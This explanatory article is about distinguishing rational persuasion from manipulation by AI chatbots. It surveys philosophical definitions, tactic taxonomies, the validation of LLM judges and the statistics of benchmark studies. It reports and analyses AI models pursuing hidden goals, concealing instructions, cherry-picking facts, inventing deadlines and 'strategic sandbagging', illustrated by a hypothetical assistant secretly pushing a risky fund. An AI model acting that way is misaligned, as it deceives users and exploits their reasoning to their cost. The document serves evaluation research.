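# How to Tell Whether AI Persuasion Is Rational or Manipulative: Methods and Evidence

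## What separates rational persuasion from manipulation

AI persuasion happens when an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this in everyday conversations about money, health and politics. They sometimes persuade by giving a person good reasons and sometimes by bypassing the person's reasoning, which most writers call manipulation. Philosophers have disagreed about how to distinguish the two since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers who want to measure manipulation now face the same disagreement.

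In a hypothetical case, a woman with some savings asks an AI assistant whether she should start investing. She is considering two funds, a safe one and a risky one. The company that runs the assistant has secretly told it to promote the risky fund. Before the conversation, she thinks the risky fund has a 40% chance of beating the safe one over five years. Afterwards, she thinks it has an 80% chance. Her belief shift, which is the second estimate minus the first, is 40 percentage points.

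Several different conversations could produce that number. Perhaps the assistant laid out the fees, long-run returns and worst years of both funds, and she worked through them and changed her mind. Perhaps it told her that the offer closed at midnight and that her friends would retire while she was still working. Or perhaps she spent the ten minutes thinking about an article she had read that morning, and would have reached 80% without the assistant. We can't tell these conversations apart by the size of the shift, which is the same in all three, and a larger shift would not be evidence of manipulation, since a good argument can move someone further than a trick. We can't use the secret instruction either, because the assistant had it in all three.

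### Five kinds of influence

| Term | Meaning | In the investment case |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Influence through relevant reasons and evidence which a person can examine and reject | The assistant compares the fees and past returns of both funds |
| Manipulation | Influence that gets round or weakens a person's reasoning | It invents a deadline so that she decides before she checks |
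| Deception | Deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief | It tells her that the risky fund has never had a losing year, when it has had three |
| Coercion | Narrowing someone's options until only one is reasonable | It threatens to freeze her account unless she invests |
| Nudging | Deliberately altering the setting in which someone chooses, while leaving the options open | The sign-up form arrives with the risky fund already ticked |

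The distinctions largely follow Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, an article on online influence that much of the later AI work cites. They point out that persuasion and coercion differ morally but are both forthright, in that people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. They treat deception as one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also exploit guilt or desire without creating a false belief. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by such models, offers a way to avoid this problem by reserving the term "strategic deception" for a model that deceives selectively, depending on its rewards or instructions.

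Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. Susser and colleagues consider a nutrition label innocent because it helps people think, but they consider putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative because it works outside awareness and uses a bias. Defenders of nudging answer that something has to be at eye level. The philosopher Robert Noggle has a good reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), which is that some influence being unavoidable does not make every deliberate use of it acceptable. Passengers on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

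### What philosophers take manipulation to be

Noggle's entry covers most of the proposed definitions of manipulation, and nearly all of them have a counterexample. One group of definitions holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, wrote similarly that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Taken literally, bypassing reason describes subliminal advertising, if that worked as popularly believed, but almost nothing that people do to each other in conversation. The definition covers far too much if bypassing means any non-rational influence. For example, a candidate who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, but few people would say he manipulates the panel. More recent versions, such as Massimo Renzo's, hold that the manipulator makes someone reason worse rather than bypassing their reasoning.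 Noggle finds this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the reasons that count are those the person has or those they think they have, or whether they are moral or prudential.

Noggle, Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill have defended the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery that includes more than lying. On this view, beliefs ought to be true, emotions ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator gets someone to fall short of one of these standards, as Iago does when he feeds Othello's jealousy. Nagging is a problem for this view because a teenager who asks for a phone forty times may cause only weariness, without creating a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Defenders of the view also differ over whose standards apply. Mills requires the manipulator to know that the reasons are bad, whereas for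 Jason Hanna it matters whether they are bad in fact. Someone testing a language model would therefore need evidence of what the model represents as true under Mills's version, but only the facts about the two funds under Hanna's.

Some writers see manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, a view that easily accounts for nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described the model case in 1986, in which a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it. The view does not account for pure misdirection, such as sleight of hand in a swindle, which puts no pressure on anybody. Most of these writers, though, claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among others. Joel Rudinow had already proposed in 1978 that manipulation involves either trickery or pressure, which covers both kinds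 of example but does not explain what they have in common. Noggle has recently suggested that both work by inducing a mistake, with the victim of trickery adopting a faulty state of mind and the victim of pressure choosing against her own better judgement.

Susser and colleagues, whose account has had the most influence on AI research, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, without her being aware of it or easily able to become aware of it. Work on chatbots still draws on this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion on the grounds that manipulation is often covert and exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

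Barnhill gives the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend openly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels terrible and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts at covert influence, and add that strictly speaking manipulation succeeds only while its target is unaware of it. Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that this makes the wrong person responsible. Whether Mike manipulated Janice would depend on how alert she was, and the natural policy would be to train the victims. Defining manipulation by *attempted* hiding would avoid that objection, and Susser and colleagues do write that attempted covertness is central, so the objection may apply to them less than Klenk allows.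 But that definition would still exclude Mike's case, because he does not try to hide anything.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates another person when he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk now calls this view "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), "carelessness" too often suggested laziness, whereas schemers tend to be careful. The view is useful for studying software because Klenk interprets "aim" as function in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025). A tester can therefore ask whether revealing reasons explains why a system influences people as it does, without assuming that the system has a mind.

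An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it is too broad. By that definition, a parent who gets a toddler into his coat by making a game of it is a manipulator, and so are many shopkeepers. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. Moti Gorin imagined a harder case, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections. Klenk thinks she manipulates them. On the plainer definition, influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning, she does not, because her voters' reasoning works as it should. The investment assistant could be in her position, giving accurate arguments only because they persuade this particular user. An honest adviser might have written the same transcript, so if Klenk is right, the transcript alone could not show that the assistant wasn't manipulating the user.

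Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, in which no single feature is essential. Barnhill's later advice is to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

### Four axes for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that manipulate without being designed to. It describes such systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

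A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues formalize this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the system's decision, relevant features of the world and the system's reward. If a path runs from the decision to the reward through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to control those beliefs. An assistant rewarded for sales in training would have this incentive, because a path would run from its recommendation through the user's confidence in a fund to the user's purchase. The assistant might still never act on the incentive because it lacks the data or ability, so an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation. An incentive is not strictly necessary either, because a network with random weights could produce manipulative text by an extremely unlikely chance. It is more likely that a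 model would imitate manipulative passages in its training text, and examining its stated objective would not reveal this risk.

Intent here means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This use of the word implies no view about machine minds. Intent alone is not sufficient for manipulation, since a good teacher also plans her effect on a class. It is harder to say whether intent is necessary. If the definition does not require it, a system that once stumbles on a manipulative line while trying out actions at random counts as a manipulator, which seems too strict. But requiring intent makes the definition depend on a property that researchers do not agree how to measure, though there are several competing formal tests.

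The closest Carroll and colleagues come to a firm requirement for manipulation is covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. They argue that if she is aware, the system has persuaded her if she assents and coerced her if she does not. Janice's guilt trip fits neither description well, because she knows what her father is doing and gives in, yet still has other options. Covertness is not sufficient for manipulation either. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at an operation without the patient noticing, which does not make the nurse manipulative. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of, since she may not know how a chatbot was trained, what instructions it has, how it picks its words, or even that it is there. Hardly anyone understands how a language model works, so if that kind of ignorance counts, almost every conversation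 with one is covert.

The difficulty with defining manipulation by harm is mostly about values. Rational persuasion can end badly, so harm is not sufficient, and it is doubtful that harm is necessary, since a paternalistic nudge may leave someone better off. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this test requires estimating how the person would have changed anyway, which is hard because people's views change all the time for ordinary reasons. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it harms anyone, would make a tutoring program count as manipulative for ordering its exercises to teach more mathematics.

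### Process and outcome

Faced with so many contested conditions, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, put the weight on how an influence works. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, defines an output of a model as manipulative when three things hold:

1. The model communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
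2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide) or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output shares the first condition but replaces the others with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition mentions intent or covertness, which makes both easier to apply to a transcript, but both still depend on the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues regard technical language that a person cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, so a page of volatility statistics might be a fair argument to a fund manager and manipulation to a first-time investor. They also acknowledge that the two kinds mix in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and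 shame a client about his body in the same session, so a tester usually does better to classify single moves than whole conversations.

Their second distinction is between process harm, the wrong done by interfering with someone's reasoning, and outcome harm, the damage done by what that person comes to believe or do as a result of the persuasion. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but either may lead to outcome harm. If the assistant frightens the user into the risky fund and the fund then doubles, she has suffered process harm even though she made money. If it advises her honestly and the fund collapses, she has suffered only outcome harm. European law focuses on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

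In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether online technology reduces anyone's autonomy. If they are right, a count of manipulative moves in a transcript is evidence of process harm but falls short of proving it.

Researchers draw a similar distinction when they measure manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind. One group of them closely resembles the invented case. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, with a five-year horizon, while a model argued for one of the funds. The team measured the model's propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative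 tactics under given conditions, which the team computed as the share of its responses that contain at least one of eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. Efficacy is how far contact with the model changes beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group, which in these experiments read static information cards.

Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the looser proxy, and they call it *persuasive* efficacy because a participant who changes her mind may have responded to the honest arguments in the conversation, to the tactics, or to both. A high efficacy score could even mean that the model taught people something. Propensity has the opposite weakness, since a model may use tactics constantly without changing anyone's mind. They found that the frequency of tactics did not consistently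 predict success, which is reason enough to treat the two measures separately.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the user keeps all her savings in cash, and the assistant tells her that with inflation at 3% her money will buy about 14% less in five years. The figure is correct and it frightens her, but her fear alone doesn't make the warning manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when the smoker learns nothing new from them. On the trickery account, whether an emotional appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion suits the facts. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise define fearmongering as exaggerating or fabricating dangers. Akbulut and colleagues used a list of tactics with a broader heading, "appeals to fear", and someone who labelled transcripts by that heading alone would probably mark the inflation warning.

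However, a fear can be proportionate and still be irrelevant to the decision. The user is choosing between two funds, and the safe one may keep pace with inflation. If it does, the assistant has given her a proportionate fear of holding cash and let that fear count in favour of the risky fund. A tester would have to know something about the funds to notice this.

A hidden goal that benefits the user raises a different problem. Suppose the risky fund does suit her because she is 28, has an emergency reserve and will not need this money for decades. The assistant gives her sound arguments and conceals only its instruction to promote the fund. She can expect to gain, but that does not clear the assistant. As Noggle observes, pointing out that paternalistic nudges help people does not settle the argument about them. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it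 always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it.

Definitions differ on whether this is manipulation. Radim Belohrad, who thinks that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, could say that it is. Susser and colleagues also require the exploitation of a vulnerability, and it is unclear whether sound arguments exploit one. Under the 2024 definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, the assistant is probably not manipulating her, unless its silence about the instruction amounts to misrepresenting information. Akbulut and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, describe rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals, and the assistant does not meet that standard. It is sensible to judge the arguments and the concealment separately. Even if the arguments are faultless, the concealment leads her to take as neutral advice what she would have discounted from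 a salesman.

The discount matters most when the assistant selects its facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling him about recent crashes, all of them real. In the investment case, suppose there are ten relevant facts of equal weight, five in favour of each fund. A user who heard all ten would stay at 40%, but the assistant mentions only the five that favour the risky fund, and she goes to 80%. The fault lies entirely in what the assistant left out, because every statement was true and she drew a reasonable conclusion from what she heard.

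El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion, but none of the eight tactics in the later experiments corresponds to it. Those experiments could not isolate its effect either, because the control group's information cards were also one-sided. A simple rule against selection would not work, since every answer leaves something out. A barrister can present one side without manipulating anyone, because the court knows whose side she is on and will hear the other. But the user does not know that the assistant has a side, and no one will argue the other one.

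### What a tester can ask

Checking whether each statement is true would miss the selective use of facts. Checking for emotional language would flag the inflation warning as manipulative, and checking how well the user fared would not count the hidden goal as manipulation. Researchers have therefore developed several kinds of test, which measure different aspects of the same conversation.

1. Does the text contain manipulative tactics? An invented deadline should show up here. A one-sided set of true facts may not.
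2. Did the model produce the influence because of the effect it would have on her? It would help to know whether the assistant gives the same advice without the instruction to promote the fund.
3. Did she know that the assistant was trying to influence her, by what means and to what end?
4. Did the conversation change what she believes or does? Her own move from 40% to 80% cannot show this, because nobody knows what she would have thought without the conversation. The answer has to come from comparing groups of people.
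5. Did the evidence justify the change, counting what the assistant left out as well as what it told her?

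## Labelling manipulative tactics in the text

Someone who suspected the investment assistant of manipulation would probably start by reading the transcript for tricks. Researchers do this at scale, with a written list of tactics and a language model that does most of the reading. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a list of tactics.
2. Define each tactic, with borderline examples that count and others that don't.
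3. Choose the unit to label, such as a single reply or a whole conversation.
4. Have people label a sample.
5. Instruct a language model, known as an LLM judge, to apply the same definitions.
6. Validate the judge by comparing its labels with people's.
7. Run the judge over all the transcripts and report how often the tactics appear.

The choices made along the way affect the final rate, some of them by a lot.

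### Five lists of tactics

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind picked eight tactics from the 2024 catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues, after outside experts advised them which ones most threaten a person's ability to deliberate. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) took seven from Noggle's encyclopedia entry, partly because the public already knows what guilt-tripping and peer pressure are. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) started from dark patterns, the design tricks websites use to push people into purchases and subscriptions, and looked for the ones that a chatbot subscription business would have reason to use. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew its 15 tactics from older research on persuasion. The 15 strategies in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also include behaviours from research on sycophancy and on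 strategy games.

| List | Tactics | Unit | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, doubt in one's environment, doubt in one's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity | One reply | Flattery, most plain lies, selective true facts |
| Contro and colleagues | Guilt-tripping, peer pressure, negging (undermining someone's self-esteem), reciprocity pressure, gaslighting, emotional blackmail, fear enhancement | Whole conversation | Plain lies, false deadlines, selective true facts |
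| Kran and colleagues | Brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, posing as a person, harmful content, sneaking (changing the sense of a text while rewording it) | One reply to one prompt | False urgency, false scarcity, shaming people who decline, most selective true facts |
| Liu and colleagues | Fifteen tactics under emotional manipulation, coercive control, deception and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Whole conversation | No group for selective true facts |
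| Yue and colleagues | Fifteen strategies, including fabrication, fake authority, flattery, false urgency, emotional blackmail and feigned neutrality | Four-turn dialogue | Pressure to conform, selective true facts unless the model's private reasoning shows a goal |

The gaps matter in the investment case. If the assistant says that the risky fund has never had a losing year, it is lying, but the lie doesn't clearly fit any of Google DeepMind's eight tactics. An invented midnight deadline does fit one, but Kran and colleagues left out false urgency, reasoning that language models rarely use countdowns or time-limited offers. An assistant instructed to sell a fund may well use them.

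None of the five lists works well for answers that use only true facts but select them to favour one side. Such an answer contains no phrase for a labeller to mark, and only someone who knows the omitted facts would notice that they are missing.

Yue and colleagues come closest with "strategic sandbagging", which includes filtering out or hiding alternatives while appearing neutral. However, their rules also require the model to have settled on a goal in its private reasoning, so a tester who sees only the conversation can't apply them. Brand bias covers slanted comparisons, but only those that favour the chatbot's own maker. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandao instead labelled whether the user solicited a product recommendation in 630 simulated conversations. That label would identify an assistant that brought up a fund unprompted. But the user in the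 invented case asked about investing and already had both funds in mind, so the recommendation would probably count as solicited.

Liu and colleagues' tasks provide part of a solution. Each includes facts about the real situation, such as a product's actual quality, that the persuading model can see and its target can't. A judge with the same facts could check which ones the persuader left out.

### Definitions and units

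Labellers using two lists with similar headings can still label the same sentence differently. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates or invents a danger, so the accurate inflation warning doesn't qualify. Contro and colleagues define fear enhancement as directing someone's attention to a feared result of not complying, and intensifying that fear to get compliance. Their definition doesn't require exaggeration, so a labeller could reasonably mark the warning as fear enhancement.

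Google DeepMind's heading for urgency is "false urgency or scarcity", but its definition covers pressing someone to decide by emphasising a limited timeframe, whether or not the limit is real. An honest adviser would mention a tax allowance that expires on Friday. A labelling guide could therefore include borderline examples, in which a real deadline doesn't count if the assistant merely reports it, but does count if the assistant uses it to stop a client from checking the fees.

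How often researchers find gaslighting can depend on how broadly they define it. Contro and colleagues define it as making someone doubt their own judgement and so rely more on the manipulator's advice. Their annotators found it in 56% of the conversations in which the model was instructed only to be persuasive. Yue and colleagues use a much narrower category, "fact denial", for directly contradicting what the user says she experienced or knows, and they found no instance of it in 13,000 dialogues. They think safety training has probably suppressed such blunt denial, but they did find subtler forms. The two studies tested different models, but the definitions probably explain part of the gap. The broader definition could cover even an adviser who correctly tells a user that she has misread a table of fees, because this also makes her doubt her own judgement.

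A rate of manipulative tactics means little without knowing whether it counts replies or conversations, because a conversation offers many chances to use a tactic. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing one, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. At 30.3% per reply, 84% would. Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower the conversation figures.

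Small units of text are easier to inspect. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* highlights the wording behind each flag and gives the tactic's name and a possible hidden incentive, so the user can judge whether the flag is fair. Larger units suit tactics that take several turns, such as conceding a minor point to gain trust before pressing the main one.

### How far people agree

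Contro and colleagues recruited seven people to label their conversations. Each had to score 100% on a screening test that included matching tactics to definitions. The annotators rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that a conversation contained each tactic. Three annotators labelled each conversation in a subset of 100 so that the team could measure agreement between annotators.

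The simplest measure is the percentage of labels on which people agree, but it is misleading when tactics are rare. Suppose two people each flag ten replies out of 100 and coincide on five of them. They disagree about ten replies and agree about 90, mostly because both passed over replies that were plainly clean. Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would result from shuffling the same labels at random:

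alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Here the observed disagreement is 10% and shuffling would produce about 18%, so alpha is about 0.45. If each person had flagged 50 replies, with the same ten disagreements, shuffling would produce about 50% and alpha would be 0.80. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data that reach 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

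By that standard, people do not label manipulation very reliably. Annotators in *ChatbotManip* reached an alpha of 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative at all. For individual tactics, alpha ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for negging. Alpha can be low even when people mostly agree if one label is much more common than the other, so *ChatbotManip* also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. Emotional blackmail scored 0.24 on alpha but 0.76 on AC1, so its low alpha mostly reflected the imbalance. Gaslighting scored only 0.24 even on AC1, which fits its broad definition.

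Raters can agree very closely when the definitions are narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined farewell messages from companion apps, using six categories of tactic, such as creating a fear of missing out and ignoring the user's intention to leave. Two raters reached alphas between 0.91 and 1. Across five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, while a sixth app, Flourish, used none. Those raters had an easier task than someone labelling financial advice, because they judged a single moment in each conversation, after the user had made clear that they wanted to leave.

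Annotators can also compare two texts instead of giving each a yes-or-no label, so they don't have to decide where persuasion begins. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models’ Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) had people rate, on a relative scale, whether a short text or a model's rewrite of it used more persuasive language. But the scale measures persuasive language in general, so an honest, vivid argument could score as high as a manipulative one.

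### Validating the judge

Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge with a few worked examples in its instructions. To check it, they collected 499 replies from 271 conversations, some synthetic and some from earlier experiments with people. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and experts and team members added more.

The judge had an accuracy of 0.948 on clear examples that two to five outside professors had labelled. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.928, and its recall, the share of real instances that it flagged, was 0.938. The team then built a challenge set from up to 100 replies per tactic that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It contained many edge cases and no obvious negatives, and two people labelled each reply. On this set, accuracy fell to 0.573 and precision to 0.699.

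That accuracy may be no better than flagging every reply would achieve. Suppose the judge flagged half of the challenge replies. To match both figures, out of every 100 replies it would have flagged 35 correctly and 15 wrongly, missed 28 that used the tactic, and correctly passed 22. The tactic would then be present in 63 of the 100, so flagging every reply would give an accuracy of 0.63.

The human labels could be wrong instead. Experts relabelled a small number of replies from the challenge set, and their labels agreed more with the judge's (alpha = 0.15) than with laypeople's (alpha = −0.046). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has therefore captured a more stable, though conservative, version of the tactics than laypeople have.

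An alpha of 0.15 is weak support for this. If half of the replies contained the tactic, the experts and the judge would have agreed on about 57 or 58 out of every 100, when chance alone would give 50. With so few replies, the gap between 0.15 and −0.046 might be noise, and the team gives no error range for either figure. The team also doesn't report how far the experts agreed with one another. If they disagreed, the judge had no consistent expert standard to match. The replies were borderline cases, and alpha tends to be low on any set without easy ones, so the judge may still do better on ordinary replies.

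The choice of judge can change a rate considerably. Kran and colleagues ran 660 prompts on 14 models and had three judges label the same 9,240 replies. Their headline result, that dark patterns occurred in 48% of cases on average, is based on GPT-4o's labels, while the average was 43% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For sneaking, the rates were 79%, 66% and 49%. Agreement with human annotators also varied widely. Cohen's kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.27 for one judge on sycophancy to 0.98 for another on harmful content. The comparison between models was more consistent. All three judges, including the two from other companies, found the fewest dark patterns in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies.

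Model judges detect manipulation more accurately than they identify the tactic. On the conversations in *ChatbotManip*, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96% of the cases that humans had labelled manipulative (recall), and 87% of its flags matched the human labels (precision). For fear enhancement, it found 91% of the cases, but only 48% of its flags matched. Models did much worse on the film-script dialogue in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), with F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.16 for identifying denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalization. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

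A single high accuracy figure can hide such problems. Liu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each of the 15 tactics as absent, ambiguous or clearly present, and human checkers found 92.6% of its assessments accurate. If most tactics are absent from most conversations, a judge could reach similar accuracy largely by answering "absent".

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

In the policy conversations from Google DeepMind's experiments with people, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it had instructions to use them. The rate was 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they report no rates for their investment conversations, which are closer to the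 invented case.

The lower figure is more relevant to an assistant with a secret instruction to promote a fund, but it is also more sensitive to the judge's errors. When few replies contain a tactic, even a small rate of false alarms among the rest can account for many of the flags.

Correcting the rate requires two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of clean replies that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

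true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge's sensitivity on clear examples was 0.938. Google DeepMind does not report the judge's specificity, so the 0.95 used here is an assumption. The true rate is then (0.088 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.938 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.038 ÷ 0.888, or about 4.3%.

| Out of 1,000 replies | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
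| Contain a tactic | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Clean | 48 | 909 | 957 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, 48 of the 88 flags are false. The same correction lowers the higher rate only slightly, from 30.3% to 28.5%.

The assumed specificity is probably too low for ordinary conversations. It is close to the specificity implied by the judge's results on clear examples, if the team pooled those results across the tactics. But the judge checks every reply for eight tactics. If it had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag about 34% of clean replies, far more than the 8.8% of all replies it flagged.

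A set of synthetic control dialogues is a better guide to the judge's specificity. The model was instructed only to help a simulated user reach a decision, and the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies. Even if all of those flags were false, the specificity would be 0.981, and the corrected rate would be 7.5% instead of 4.3%. About a fifth of the flags outside the control dialogues would then be false.

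The sensitivity may also be wrong, because it was measured on clear examples and real conversations contain borderline ones. If the judge caught only 60% of the tactics, with a specificity of 0.981, the true rate would be about 12%. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, then, an observed 8.8% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 12%. A tester could narrow this range by having people label a random sample of replies from the real conversations, including those the judge did not flag. The difference in rates between the two sets of instructions is much more reliable, because it remains large under all of these corrections.

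### Comparing thirteen models

Yue and colleagues used tactic labels to compare models with one another. They generated scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened them by hand and kept 1,000, divided equally between emotional support, unclear rules, civic questions, consumer advice and life planning. In each scenario, one of 13 models played an assistant for four turns, and GPT-4o played the user. The assistant's instructions contained a target (a "hidden KPI"), a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention the target. GPT-4o also scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150.

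The four models with average manipulation scores above 30 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each differed significantly from each of the other nine, and 28 of those 36 differences were large. The four also rank high on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so more capable models may carry more risk of manipulation. But GPT-5.4 had a lower manipulation score than those four, despite having the second-highest Arena score of the models compared. Yue and colleagues think safety training or other design choices may explain this.

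The scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Two of the three most frequent strategies were tactical deception and strategic sandbagging, which both involve pursuing a hidden aim while appearing neutral or aligned with the user. The instructions give the model an aim and forbid it to mention that aim, so a model that follows them will tend to score on both. When the team instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependency each fell by more than a point, but its scores for tactical deception and strategic sandbagging rose. The team suggests that the increase may reflect more cautious wording, which would mean that the judge treated some caution as manipulation.

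The judge's instructions probably made this more likely. They describe covert manipulation as subtle, ask for as many strategies as possible in each turn, and warn against giving a zero lightly. A total of 30 is therefore a poor measure of how manipulative a model is in absolute terms, though it can still be compared with another model's total from the same judge.

To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 dialogues from six of the models, with two people independently scoring each dialogue. The judge's totals were mostly between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120, so the team rescaled each person's scores and the judge's to the same average and spread. After rescaling, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.459, which means the judge's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. Yue and colleagues call this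 strong evidence of consistency and cite a tiny p-value, but with so many dialogues, the p-value shows little more than a correlation above zero. The rescaling also removed any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall.

Another reason for caution about GPT-5.4's lower score is that the judge, GPT-4o, came from the same company. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other two judges did. There is no direct evidence that GPT-4o favoured GPT-5.4, but adding a second judge from another company would be an easy way to check.

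A model's ranking on one test may not hold on another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. Most of the tests measure how well a model persuades, and only some involve manipulation. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. They also cite work closer to tactic labelling, in which Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The average correlation between those rankings was only 0.055.

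Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, and found that refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Liu and colleagues counted tactics only in the tasks that a model accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of their unethical tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted, so it would look safe if refusals counted as zeros and manipulative if they were left out. Counting refusals as zeros shows what users would meet across all requests, while leaving them out shows what happens once the model has agreed to persuade, as it has with the user asking about the two funds.

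## Testing whether the model intended the influence

Suppose the investment assistant invents a deadline. It may have done so because a deadline makes this user more likely to buy, or because its training text included a lot of sales copy, which is full of deadlines. A labeller would mark the reply the same way in either case, but the assistant's behaviour should differ in other situations. An assistant that uses deadlines to make a sale should stop using them once the sale is certain, and should switch to another tactic if a filter blocks them. An assistant that only imitates sales copy would probably do neither.

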